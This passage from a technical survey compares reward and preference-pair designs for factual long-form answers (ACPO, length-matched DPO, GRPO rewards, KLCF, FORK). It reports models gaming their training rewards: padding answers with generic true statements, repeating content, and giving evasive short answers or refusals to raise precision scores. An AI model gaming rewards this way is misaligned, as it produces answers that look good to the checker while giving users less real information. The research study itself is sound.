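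The researchers tested whether brevity alone can explain the gains by running a control that always prefers Phi-3's shortest sample. They also ran a control that always prefers the longest sample, and a version of ACPO without the −1 for unrepeated sentences. The results are for biographies.

| Chosen answer | T | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 85.3 | 36.6 | 48.7 | 42.9% |
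| Highest ACPO score | 67.1 | 34.8 | 32.3 | 51.8% |
| Highest score without the −1 | 99.7 | 46.8 | 52.9 | 46.9% |
| Longest | 97.6 | 40.3 | 57.3 | 41.3% |
| Shortest | 10.6 | 4.5 | 6.1 | 42.8% |

The model trained on the shortest answers lost about 88% of its true claims and 88% of its false ones, so its precision barely changed. ACPO cut the number of claims by only 21% and raised precision by almost nine points. For this model, the improvement depended on which sentences the training favoured, and brevity alone does not explain it. Brevity may still contribute, since a model can avoid ACPO's penalty for an inconsistent sentence by leaving it out.

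The version without the −1 penalty had the most true claims, but it also had more false claims than the untrained model. Credit for repeated sentences was enough to increase detail, and the penalty reduced the errors.

The shortest-answer result is less clear if the precision figures include FActScore's default penalty for answers with fewer than ten claims. The average of 10.6 claims is close to that limit, so many of the biographies probably fell below it. An eight-claim answer with 55% precision would score 43% after the penalty, so the short biographies may have been more accurate than they appear. Random trimming did raise precision in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*.

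## Length-matched pairs and a three-part reward at Meta

ACPO's balancing equalised the average length of chosen and rejected answers, but the two answers in a pair could still differ greatly in length. *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, by Chen and colleagues at Meta, instead matched lengths within each pair. The team also trained another model with online reinforcement learning, using a reward that can include credit for true claims and for relevance.

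Both models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and learned to write out their reasoning before answering. The researchers had found that existing reasoning models make more factual errors than comparable models without such training. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7% precision on their tests, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

### The pair filter

Llama 4 generated 7,000 fact-seeking questions, such as why some materials conduct electricity better than others. Chen and colleagues used 3,000 of them for supervised fine-tuning (SFT). They sampled ten answers to each question and trained the model on the one with the highest factual precision, regardless of its length.

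They used the other 4,000 questions for DPO:

1. They sampled ten answers to each question and measured their precision with VeriScore.
2. Of the 45 possible pairs, they considered only those with a precision margin above 0.1 and nearly equal lengths.
3. From these they took the pair with the largest margin.
4. If no pair met both conditions, they dropped the question.

With l_c and l_r as the lengths of the chosen and rejected answers, the length condition is

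$$
\left|1 - \frac{l_c}{l_r}\right| \le 0.1
$$

If the rejected answer has 300 words, the chosen one must have between 270 and 330, so a perfectly accurate 150-word answer can't be paired with it.

This left about 3,700 pairs, so fewer than one question in ten dropped out. Questions are likely to fail the test if all ten answers are about equally precise, perhaps because the subject is very familiar or very obscure, or if the precise answers are much shorter than the imprecise ones. Length bias is strongest in the second group, but that group may also include questions the model should answer more briefly. Chen and colleagues do not describe the dropped questions.

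The sampling instructions may have reduced the bias before any filtering. They called for "as many specific details and examples as possible", which should make very short answers rare.

### What equal length leaves uncontrolled

Two answers of equal length can contain very different numbers of claims. Suppose a model writes two 150-word biographies:

| | T | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
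| Dense biography | 24 | 15 | 9 | 0.63 |
| Sparse biography | 12 | 10 | 2 | 0.83 |

The pair meets both conditions, and DPO then trains the model to prefer the biography with five fewer true claims. A limit on the difference in S would prevent this, but Chen and colleagues did not use one.

The filter also does not control for vagueness. "Several people died" is about as long as "six people died" and much easier to support. The sampling prompt demonstrates this kind of change in a worked example about the Haymarket Riot of 1886, where uncertainty over whether the death toll was two or six leads to the wording "multiple casualties". This is a sensible way to avoid errors, but some of the gain in precision may come from less specific claims.

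VeriScore does not check relevance, and nothing in the filter does either.

It is also unclear which text the 10% limit covers. Elsewhere in the paper, a "response" includes both the reasoning and the answer. If the limit applies to both together, the answers could still differ a lot in length.

In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) show how correcting one feature can shift the problem to another. They trained a small Llama model with reinforcement learning and subtracted a length penalty from its reward. The answers became shorter, but the model also expressed more confidence and answered fewer open trivia questions correctly. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. Filtering pairs is a different kind of correction, so the result may not carry over, but winners could still differ from losers in vagueness or in how easy their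 claims are, even when length no longer separates them.

### Detail recovered, judged quality lost

The researchers tested the models on six sets of prompts. GPT-4o judged each model's answers against those of the original Llama model, so a win rate of 50% means it rated the two equally good.

| Model | Precision | S | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| SFT | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
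| SFT and DPO | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |

The model made about a quarter fewer true claims after SFT. This is the stage that selected answers by precision with no limit on length, so the drop fits the expected bias. However, the worked examples also taught the model to leave out details it was unsure of, and the paper does not separate the two effects.

DPO brought the number of true claims slightly above the original level. The paper does not give the number of unsupported claims for these two models, but the precision and detail level on each test imply about 13 per answer after SFT and 11 after DPO. Both figures are probably somewhat high, because the same calculation gives 27 for the original model, compared with the published 22.1.

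The average hides large differences between tests:

| Test | Precision before | Precision after DPO | S before | S after DPO | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 60.0% | 79.7% | 36.8 | 32.4 | 47.2% |
| FAVA | 48.3% | 70.5% | 30.7 | 26.6 | 33.7% |
| Alpaca Fact | 60.2% | 79.2% | 30.7 | 33.9 | 32.5% |
| Biographies | 25.9% | 46.6% | 10.3 | 12.1 | 48.3% |
| Factory-Hard | 22.2% | 50.9% | 7.8 | 16.4 | 30.1% |
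| FactBench-Hard | 53.3% | 79.7% | 28.3 | 33.0 | 35.0% |

On Factory-Hard, a set of questions chosen because models answer them badly, DPO more than doubled both precision and the number of true claims, but the judge preferred the original model's answers 70% of the time. DPO doesn't give a model a new source of facts. The reasoning may have helped the model recall some of the extra claims, but the low win rate suggests that many of them did not answer the question.

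A less accurate model can have a higher win rate. GPT-4o preferred the reasoning model QwQ to the related Qwen 2.5 in 68% of comparisons, although QwQ's precision was 13 points lower. A low win rate is therefore evidence of how useful or complete an answer looks, but only weak evidence of its accuracy.

#### Whether the filter made the difference

Chen and colleagues write that matching lengths helped prevent the model from exploiting length. They report no DPO run without the filter, so its effect is unmeasured. The recovery in detail after SFT is not enough to show that the filter worked, because precision-ranked pairs can increase detail without length matching.

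Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Under-Alignment*, provide an example. They sampled biographies of famous people, compared every answer with every other by FActScore precision, and dropped only the ties. DPO on roughly 2,700 of these pairs had the following effect:

| Model and test | S before | S after | U before | U after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
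| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 27.4 | 29.2 | 6.0 | 4.3 | 82.1% | 87.4% |
| Llama-2 7B, FAVA | 18.5 | 19.1 | 12.0 | 11.5 | 60.4% | 62.4% |
| Llama-3 8B, biographies | 33.9 | 35.8 | 5.4 | 3.2 | 86.4% | 91.9% |
| Llama-3 8B, FAVA | 27.0 | 29.2 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 69.1% | 72.3% |

The number of true claims rose in all four comparisons. The test was small, with 44 biographies and 100 FAVA questions, and the models already had a lot of information about the people in the training set. On less familiar subjects, where accuracy may fall faster with length, unfiltered pairs could do more harm.

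### More pairs and wider margins

The filter selects pairs with the largest available precision margin, on the reasonable assumption that the model learns more from clearer differences. To test this, Yuan and colleagues divided their pairs into three groups, with margins of up to 0.1, from 0.1 to 0.2, and above 0.2. They trained Llama-2 7B separately on each group, using the same number of pairs. The middle group gave the best results on tests other than biographies.

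Adding more pairs did not reliably help either. As the number of pairs grew, results on biographies and FAVA soon levelled off, and accuracy on short questions about famous people fell sharply.

Their explanation is that the labels measure agreement with outside sources, which may have little to do with what the model knows. Another explanation is chance. The largest of 45 margins is partly luck, so it may overstate how much better the winner is, even when the pair is matched for length.

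Yuan and colleagues instead suggested more detailed feedback. They split the answers into single facts and asked the model many times whether each was true. When its replies about a fact varied, they paired a correct reply with an incorrect one. Adding these *atomic preferences* to the biography pairs raised the average DPO score across all tests for both models, mostly because of gains on short questions. On FAVA, however, adding them lowered Llama-3's number of true claims from 29.2 to 25.4 and its precision from 72.3% to 69.5%.

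A later result supports giving clear differences more weight. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) describes F-DPO, which labels each answer as factual or not and emphasises pairs whose labels differ. It also corrects pairs in which the chosen answer is less factual than the rejected one. F-DPO reduced hallucinations more than standard DPO on seven models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. But its training data included deliberately falsified answers, so its clear differences may be more reliable than wide margins between ordinary samples.

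### Correcting for length inside DPO

A filter discards every pair outside its limits. An alternative is to keep all the pairs and add a length term to the DPO loss, as Park, Rafailov and colleagues did for human preferences in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024).

They had the opposite problem, because people tend to prefer longer answers. In one set of dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens (words or parts of words) and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2. These differences are only 5% and 8%, but DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. Chen and colleagues' 10% tolerance would allow differences of this size in every pair, and they do not report whether their chosen answers were shorter on average.

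Checking the training data may not reveal a length bias. DPO implicitly scores each answer as β times the logarithm of the ratio of its probability after training to its probability before. Park and colleagues found little or no relation between this score and length on the training pairs, but on answers the trained model wrote, length explained 30% to 46% of the variation in the score.

Their loss for one pair is

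$$
-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r \mid x)} + \alpha\left(|y_c| - |y_r|\right)\right)
$$

where |y| is the number of tokens in an answer. This follows from subtracting α|y| from the reward that the model should maximise, so a positive α penalises length. When the chosen answer is longer, the new term is positive. The loss is then lower from the start, and the pair has less influence on training. When the chosen answer is shorter, the pair has more influence.

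For precision-ranked pairs, whose winners tend to be shorter, a positive α would make the bias worse. The sign has to change. Suppose the chosen answer has 200 tokens and the rejected one 250. At the start of training, both logarithms are zero, which gives:

| α | Length term | Loss | Weight of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −0.5 | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| 0 (ordinary DPO) | 0 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| −0.01 | 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.38 |

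The last column, 1 minus the value of σ, determines how strongly the pair changes the model. With α = −0.01, a pair with a shorter winner counts for about a quarter less than in ordinary DPO.

A negative α rewards every additional token, including those in false claims, so it could encourage padding. Park and colleagues note that their derivation also works for features other than length. The length term could therefore be replaced with −γ(S_c − S_r), where S is the number of supported claims and γ is positive. Pairs whose winner has fewer supported claims would then get less weight. Park and colleagues tested only length, with a positive α and a 2.8-billion-parameter model. This kept answers much closer in length to the SFT model's and improved the win rate at equal length by up to 20%.

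Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, propose a correction that doesn't require choosing whether to penalise or reward length. DPO sums log-probability ratios over tokens, so a longer answer contributes more terms. Their method randomly samples the same number of tokens from both answers and compares only those. This removes the imbalance in the calculation, but the labels can still favour shorter answers.

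Another option is to correct the ranking before making any pairs. *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) describes adding a length penalty to the score used to rank answers. The researchers tuned the penalty until the average length difference between chosen and rejected answers fell from 1,031 to −21. If the score were precision, the penalty would have to become a length bonus.

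### The three-part reward

In their online experiments, Chen and colleagues replaced pairs with a numerical reward:

$$
R = \frac{S}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+S) + \mu J
$$

The first term is precision, with 1 added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. The second term rewards true claims, but each additional one adds less. The logarithm rises by 0.61 between 5 and 10 true claims and by only 0.12 between 40 and 45. J is 1 if a judge prefers the response over one from the original Llama model, and 0 otherwise. The constants λ and μ set the weights. A response in the wrong format gets −1.

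The judge is the original Llama model, which writes its own answer to the question and compares it with the response being scored. It is instructed not to be influenced by length and not to verify facts, so this term mainly rewards relevance and general quality. With μ = 0.1, winning the comparison adds as much reward as about ten percentage points of precision.

Training uses a version of group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The model generates four answers to each question, and training raises the probability of those with above-average rewards and lowers the probability of the others. Unlike in DPO, the size of the reward difference matters, so an answer barely above average has little effect.

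This requires fact-checking during training. The original VeriScore software took about two minutes per answer. Chen and colleagues ran its steps in parallel on 32 GPUs and cut the time to less than five seconds.

#### Applying it to the short and long biographies

In the earlier example, the five-claim biography has an expected 4.75 true claims and the twenty-claim biography has 13.75. Leaving out the judge and treating these averages as actual counts gives:

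| | Five-claim answer | Twenty-claim answer |
|---|---|---|
| S/(T + 1) | 0.792 | 0.655 |
| log(1 + S) | 1.749 | 2.691 |
| Reward at λ = 0 | 0.792 | 0.655 |
| Reward at λ = 0.01 | 0.809 | 0.682 |
| Reward at λ = 0.1 | 0.967 | 0.924 |

The short answer scores higher at all three settings, though only slightly at λ = 0.1. The long answer scores higher when λ is above about 0.145.

The judge could change the result at λ = 0.1. If it rated only the long biography above the original model's answer, the long one would gain 0.1 and win by 1.024 to 0.967. The short biography would still win at λ = 0.01 and at λ = 0, the setting Chen and colleagues chose for their main model.

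### What each part of the reward did

The researchers trained five versions of the model, all starting from the SFT model. The results are averages over the six tests.

| Reward | λ | μ | T | S | U | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama, no training | – | – | 45.6 | 23.5 | 22.1 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Precision | 0 | 0 | 40.1 | 30.0 | 10.1 | 69.7% | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 48.8 | 38.3 | 10.5 | 74.5% | 36.9% |
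| Precision and judge | 0 | 0.1 | 39.8 | 29.0 | 10.8 | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| All three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 45.6 | 32.8 | 12.8 | 67.1% | 51.8% |
| All three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 61.2 | 44.2 | 17.0 | 67.0% | 45.7% |

In the second row, rewarding the model only for factuality increased the number of true claims, even compared with the original model. This is surprising because Chen and colleagues write in their introduction that a model trained with this kind of reward learned to give much shorter and less detailed answers.

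#### Why rewarding precision added detail

The extra 1 in the denominator slightly favours longer answers, but it explains little of this. At a precision of 0.7, going from 30 to 40 claims adds only about 0.006 to the reward.

The more important reason is that a model can add claims that are more likely to be true than those it already makes. As with plain precision, an extra claim helps when its chance of being true is above the current score. The SFT model's precision was about 56%, so it could usually gain by adding any claim at least 60% likely to be true.

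The biography example excluded this possibility, because every further claim was a minor fact with a 0.6 chance of being true. Suppose the model can also add fifteen general statements about the person's profession or country, each 99% likely to be true. With the five central claims, the biography then has an expected 19.6 true claims out of 20. Its precision is 0.98, and the first term of its reward is 0.933, higher than for either of the other biographies. It also has the most true claims, although fifteen of its claims give little information about the person.

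Chen and colleagues saw this happen in an early experiment. They asked a model who Leon Wildes was, the lawyer who fought John Lennon's deportation. The model answered that Wildes was an immigration attorney and that details of his work were not readily available, then gave many correct facts about immigration law. The answer scored well on both precision and detail.

The fall in the win rate to 43.5% suggests that the trained model did something similar, if less extreme. Adding the detail term lowered the win rate further, to 36.9%, even though precision rose to 74.5%. The model made 8.3 more true claims per answer and only 0.4 more false ones, so about 95% of the net increase was true. Chen and colleagues found more general statements in the answers that were correct but less pertinent. These answers made more claims than the original model's, so a judge's preference for longer answers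 is unlikely to explain the result.

The detail term was probably too small to cause this change. At λ = 0.01, going from 30.0 to 38.3 true claims adds only 0.002 to the reward, while the rise in precision adds about 0.05. The model may just have moved further in that run towards a strategy that the precision term already rewarded. The table gives one result per setting and doesn't show how much repeated runs would vary.

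#### What the judge changed

Adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate from 43.5% to 54.4%, while the number of true claims fell by only 1.0 and the number of false claims rose by 0.7. Two models with almost the same claim counts can therefore differ considerably in how useful their answers appear, so counting true claims cannot replace checking relevance.

With the judge in place, the detail term was more of a trade-off. At λ = 0.01, the model made 3.8 more true claims and 2.0 more false ones. Raising λ to 0.1 added another 11.4 true and 4.2 false claims, but the win rate fell below 50%. That model has the second-highest S − U, at 27.2. The model with the highest, 27.8, has the lowest win rate.

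The main model (λ = 0, μ = 0.1) has no explicit reward for detail beyond the small effect of the denominator. It makes 23% more true claims than the original model, but the increase is uneven across tests. The number hardly changed on LongFact and FAVA, while on Factory-Hard it rose from 7.8 to 20.2, about two fifths of the total gain. Factory-Hard was also the only test on which the main model's win rate stayed below 50%, at 47.1%. The model's answers may therefore still contain some irrelevant material on the questions that are hardest for it.

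Training and evaluation both followed VeriScore's method, but used different language models to extract and check claims. Chen and colleagues did not have people check the answers, so the model may have learned to write the kinds of claims that VeriScore accepts. When Amatya and colleagues reran the experiment with a tenth of the training, precision rose slightly and the number of true claims fell.

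The paper prints one pair of answers, about Bellevue Hospital in New York. The original model wrongly says the hospital was founded in April 1738 and invents a founder, while the trained model gives the correct year, 1736. The original model also invents a precise number of emergency visits, while the trained model writes that the emergency department is one of the busiest in the city. The trained model also gives both the founding year and the full address twice, and adds that the hospital played a critical role during the COVID-19 pandemic, "like many healthcare facilities". VeriScore can count each repetition as another true claim.

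## Three online rewards meant to keep answers informative

The detail term Chen and colleagues used credits each extra true claim but doesn't set how many an answer needs. Three other online rewards each compare answers with a different standard of sufficient information: the model's own answer from before training, a list of facts the model already knows, or a rubric written for the question. All three methods train with versions of GRPO, but parts of their rewards could also rank or filter fixed preference pairs.

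### The earlier model as the standard

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small reasoning models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Their reward for long answers is

$$
R = C - 0.2F - 0.2D
$$

C is 1 if the reference documents support every claim in the answer, and 0 otherwise. F is 1 if a judge model finds formatting errors such as meaningless repetition. D penalises answers that lack detail. The judge sets it to 1 for a sufficient answer with no extra detail, 0.5 for one with some extra detail, and 0 for a rich and comprehensive one.

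An all-or-nothing score favours short answers even more strongly than precision does. In the earlier example, the five central claims have a 77% chance of all being true, so the short biography has an expected reward of 0.57 even after the full penalty for thinness. The twenty claims in the long biography have a less than 0.1% chance of all being true, so its expected reward is almost zero.

The next table shows how training affected results on biographies, LongFact and Facts Grounding, a test with questions about a supplied document. S and U come from multiplying the published claim counts by the published precision.

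| Model and test | T before | T after | S before | S after | U before | U after | Precision before | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo, biographies | 19.7 | 11.3 | 3.8 | 3.1 | 15.9 | 8.2 | 19.1% | 27.2% |
| MiMo, LongFact | 23.3 | 15.9 | 19.7 | 14.5 | 3.6 | 1.4 | 84.7% | 91.2% |
| MiMo, Facts Grounding | 14.2 | 5.4 | 12.1 | 5.1 | 2.1 | 0.3 | 85.2% | 94.0% |
| Qwen3, biographies | 16.6 | 8.0 | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 28.7% | 75.7% |
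| Qwen3, LongFact | 22.6 | 14.7 | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 | 89.9% | 97.3% |
| Qwen3, Facts Grounding | 8.5 | 4.2 | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 | 83.6% | 93.1% |

This is a clear case of the expected bias. True claims made up 71% to 80% of the net reduction in claims on LongFact and Facts Grounding, even though the models were given the source text on Facts Grounding.

Biographies are different because most of the original claims were false. Qwen3 gained true claims there, but this depended on the training set-up. In the runs above, the models also wrote a summary of their reasoning for the verifier to check. When the reward ignored the reasoning, Qwen3's true claims fell from 4.8 to 2.7 per biography.

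Some of the improvement came from refusals, because the evaluation counts a response with no claims as fully correct. The training data also included short questions, for which "I don't know" earned 0.1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The models carried this tendency to refuse over to biographies, where Qwen3 declined about 30% of requests and MiMo about 20%. Qwen3's share of fully correct responses rose from 5.0% to 44.2%, but if refusals account for 30 points of the 44.2, only about one request in seven produced an error-free biography.

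#### Two attempts to restore detail

Wang and colleagues describe the short answers as an evasive strategy that the penalty D did not prevent. They tried two other terms, both of which compare the new answer with one from the model before training:

- **Informative win rate.** A judge picks the answer with the higher information density and has instructions to ignore accuracy. The new answer earns 1 if it wins.
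- **Claim ratio.** The score is the number of claims in the new answer divided by the number in the old one, up to a maximum of 1.

They report these runs as training curves, without a table of accuracy and claim counts. The win-rate reward did not meaningfully increase the number of claims. The claim-ratio reward did, mainly late in training, but it gave the lowest accuracy on all three tests.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the judge, though told to ignore accuracy, kept choosing the shorter answers because the older, longer ones contained so many false statements. This fits the training questions, which the researchers had selected because MiMo answered the underlying trivia correctly only some of the time. The wording may also have contributed, since a short answer made up entirely of facts can be *denser* than a long one that contains more facts in total.

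The claim ratio's failure is easier to explain, because the ratio counts false claims as well as true ones. The all-or-nothing accuracy score, C, makes this worse because it drops to 0 after one false claim, so further false claims raise the ratio without lowering C. Dividing the number of supported claims in the new answer by the number in the old one would remove the incentive to add false claims, but Wang and colleagues did not test this.

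### The model's own knowledge as the standard

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, replace the old answer with a checklist of facts that the model has shown it can produce. Their method, KLCF, prepares the checklist before training:

1. The base model, which has had no training beyond pretraining, answers each question eight times.
2. A second model extracts the claims, and a verifier checks them against Wikipedia.
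3. A language model takes the supported claims, removes duplicates and keeps those essential to the question.

For Qwen2.5-14B, this reduced an average of 38 true claims per question to a checklist of 11. Training then compares each new answer with the checklist and marks every item as consistent with the answer, contradicted by it or missing from it. With n_c, n_x and n_m as the three counts, the reward includes

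$$
\text{recall} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x + n_m}, \qquad \text{checklist precision} = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_x}
$$

Suppose a checklist about Yo-Yo Ma has ten items. An answer that agrees with six, gets the birth year wrong and omits three has a recall of 0.6 and a checklist precision of 0.86. Deleting the birth year raises precision to 1 but leaves recall at 0.6. Correcting it raises precision to 1 and recall to 0.7, so the reward distinguishes correcting an error from omitting it.

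Neither score covers claims outside the checklist, so a third term, *truthfulness*, averages the estimated probability that each claim in the answer is true. The estimates come from a model that was trained on the verified claims and classified 83% of test claims correctly. No web search is needed during training, and calculating the rewards took 127 seconds per step, compared with 1,056 for FActScore.

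#### What the recall term changes

In the best-performing version, truthfulness has a weight of one half and the other two terms have a quarter each. The reward also includes smaller terms for format and general quality, and a penalty for answers longer than 850 tokens.

Suppose the checklist contains the five central facts and five of the minor ones, and that the truthfulness estimates are accurate. Under the three main terms, the short biography scores 0.83 and the long one 0.73. The short one still scores higher, but by much less than under precision alone, where the scores are 0.95 and 0.69. The long biography would score higher if the minor facts had more than a 76% chance of being true, whereas precision alone would require more than 95%.

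Li and colleagues tested what happens without this balance. The models in the next table all started from the Qwen2.5-14B base model, and the win rates are against it. Recall uses a target of K = 32 supported claims for LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia articles, and K = 64 for LongFact.

| Reward | LongWiki recall | LongWiki precision | LongFact recall | LongFact precision | LongFact win rate |
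|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.661 | 43.5% | 0.614 | 68.5% | – |
| Checklist terms only | 0.678 | 42.4% | 0.729 | 67.2% | 95.0% |
| All three terms | 0.681 | 55.2% | 0.776 | 70.4% | 94.6% |
| Truthfulness only | 0.369 | 72.4% | 0.633 | 79.3% | 36.8% |

The truthfulness reward estimates factual precision. When it was used alone, the model lost a large share of its true claims on LongWiki. The recall figures correspond to a drop from about 21 true claims per answer to 12. With all three rewards, precision rose by almost 12 points and recall rose slightly.

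The win rates should be interpreted with some caution because the judge, GPT-4.1, predicts which answer people would prefer and has no search results to check the facts. On Factory-Hard, it preferred the answers of the model trained only on the checklist terms 81.5% of the time, even though that model's precision was 26.6%, lower than the base model's.

#### The same reward with fixed pairs

In this paper, Li and colleagues also tested an informativeness reward directly on fixed pairs. Starting from an SFT model, they sampled eight answers per question and trained with DPO to prefer the highest-scoring answer to the lowest-scoring one. They ranked the answers by FActScore in one run and by the KLCF reward in another, without controlling for length in either. The results below are for LongFact. S is 64 times the recall, so it is too low if many answers had more than 64 true claims, and U is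 calculated from S and the precision.

| Training | Recall | S | U | Precision | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.403 | 26 | 8 | 76.0% | – |
| DPO, pairs ranked by FActScore | 0.407 | 26 | 8 | 76.5% | 47.2% |
| DPO, pairs ranked by KLCF reward | 0.432 | 28 | 8 | 77.9% | 56.9% |
| Online, FActScore | 0.406 | 26 | 7 | 78.0% | 29.6% |
| Online, KLCF reward | 0.668 | 43 | 12 | 78.3% | 79.3% |

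Changing the ranking made the pairs somewhat better on every measure, but it raised recall only about a tenth as much as the same reward did online. One likely reason is that eight samples from one model contain similar amounts of detail, so even the best of them is only a modest example to learn from. Online training scores new answers as they grow longer, so it can move well beyond the original range.

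The FActScore pairs did not reduce the number of true claims. Online training on FActScore also left that number almost unchanged on LongFact, although recall on LongWiki fell from 0.503 to 0.472. A lower count of true claims therefore does not explain the win rate of 29.6%.

#### Where the checklist falls short

The checklist cannot include a fact that the base model left out of all eight samples, however important, or a true claim that Wikipedia doesn't support. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the checklists are incomplete. When they applied the truthfulness score only to claims outside the checklist, results became slightly worse, which they attribute partly to these omissions.

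The short checklist also lets answers include a lot of other material. During training from the base model, answers went from covering about 40% of the checklist to 75%, but they also grew from about 100 tokens to 700. Most of the added text probably did not cover checklist items.

One printed example, about the lawyer Amal Clooney, shows both effects. The trained model corrects her date of birth and law school, but it also adds long sections on "Impact and Legacy" and "Challenges and Criticisms" that contain hardly any specific facts.

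### A written rubric as the standard

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for a good answer to one question, such as "names the common side effects". Rubric-based training usually rewards the weighted share of criteria that an answer meets. This is a recall score with no precision term, so it creates the opposite problem from precision-ranked pairs. An extra sentence might meet another criterion and rarely lowers the score.

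In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found that judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, add a precision term. Their reward, FORK, works as follows:

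1. A grader model checks which criteria the answer meets. The weighted share is the recall.
2. It splits the answer into units of about one sentence and matches each criterion the answer meets to the units responsible.
3. Each of these criteria has one point of credit, divided equally among its units. If two sentences serve the same criterion, each gets half a point.
4. The grader sets a minimum credit for the question. Units at or above it are *necessary*, unless they repeat an earlier one.
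5. The grader separately judges whether each unit is factually correct.
6. Precision is the share of units that are both necessary and correct. The reward is the harmonic mean of this precision and recall, or a weighted version that favours recall.

FORK's precision is stricter than factual precision, because a true but unnecessary sentence lowers it. Suppose a rubric for a biography has four equally weighted criteria, and a six-sentence answer meets three. Three of the sentences are needed to meet those criteria, one repeats an earlier point, and two are general remarks. All six are true. The recall is 0.75, FORK's precision is 0.5, and the reward is 0.6. Without the three unnecessary sentences, the reward would rise to 0.86. Factual precision and the usual rubric reward would be the same for both versions.

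#### Shorter answers with similar coverage

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions. GPT-5.4 graded the results and compared each model with the original. Lengths appear to be in characters.

| Reward | Recall | FORK precision | Length | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 22.6% | 46.6% | 2,432 | – |
| Rubric coverage | 35.7% | 25.5% | 9,195 | 3.1% |
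| Coverage with two general criteria | 37.6% | 27.6% | 8,457 | 4.3% |
| Overall preference of a judge | 27.5% | 47.5% | 3,584 | 65.4% |
| FORK | 32.5% | 53.2% | 3,533 | 68.0% |

The coverage reward nearly quadrupled the length of the answers. In one example, the model answers a question about coughing and allergies, signs off with "Stay well!", and then starts the answer again, several times. Adding general criteria that every part be necessary and every claim be correct hardly helped, probably because they were only two items on a long list.

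FORK kept most of the extra coverage with answers less than half as long. A version that gave recall more weight matched the coverage reward's 35.8% recall, with 49.0% precision. On science questions, where the coverage reward had caused less padding, FORK's win rate was 61.5%, versus 38.6% for coverage alone.

The harmonic mean was important because a simple average of precision and recall allowed the model to offset missing content with higher precision. With the simple average, recall was only 26.2%.

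FORK mostly improved what the model's answers covered and did not make them more accurate than before training. Completeness rose from 4.83 to 5.73. GPT-5.4 rated factual correctness at 4.81 out of 7, compared with 4.90 before training and 3.77 after training on coverage. Ryu and colleagues score sentences and do not report how many claims were true or false.

#### Where a rubric falls short

FORK treats any sentence that serves no criterion as unnecessary. If the rubric omits an important warning, an answer that includes the warning loses precision, whereas the usual coverage reward would ignore it. FORK therefore depends more heavily on a complete rubric.

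Graders can also give credit too easily. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 53,447 cases in which the grader used in training marked a criterion as met but three stronger models all disagreed. In 36.0% of them, the answer met only part of the criterion. In 34.6%, the grader credited something the answer had not stated, and in 29.4% it accepted a loose match, such as a sentence on the right topic without the required fact. The stronger of two graders made about one-seventh as many of these errors, but in similar proportions. KLCF also relies on a model to match answers to a list, so a vague sentence could get undeserved credit too.

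### How much each standard requires

All three standards set a different target for each question, whereas F1@K applies one number to a whole set of questions. They can still disagree widely. Consider two invented cases:

| Standard | Obscure person | Famous person, usually described briefly |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier answer | 20 claims, 4 of them true | 6 claims, all true |
| Checklist from eight samples | 5 facts | 11 facts |
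| Written rubric | 12 criteria | 12 criteria |

For the obscure person, matching the earlier answer's claim count would require many guesses, and the rubric may include facts the model has never learned. The checklist contains only facts the model has already got right, so a short answer can satisfy it. For the famous person, the earlier answer sets too low a standard. The checklist is better because it combines facts from several samples, but only the rubric can require facts the model habitually omits.

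A checklist is therefore a good way to test whether training has made a model leave out information it could have given. A rubric is a better test of whether the answer meets the reader's needs, provided that a model lacking the necessary information doesn't lose reward when its answer says so.

#### Adapting the standards to fixed pairs

With fixed pairs, the sampled answers usually come from the model before training, so they show how much detail it normally gives. A filter could require the chosen answer to have at least as many supported claims as the median sample. This would adapt the idea behind the claim ratio but count only supported claims. In the earlier pair of 150-word biographies, the filter would reject the sparse one, which has ten true claims, if the median were twelve.

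A checklist would also take little extra work to add. Ranking by precision already requires the verifier to check every claim in every sample, so the supported claims are available. They would then need to be merged where they duplicate each other and narrowed to the important facts, and each answer compared with the resulting list. The ranking could include recall on the checklist, as in Li and colleagues' DPO run, or a filter could discard pairs in which the chosen answer covers fewer items than the rejected one.

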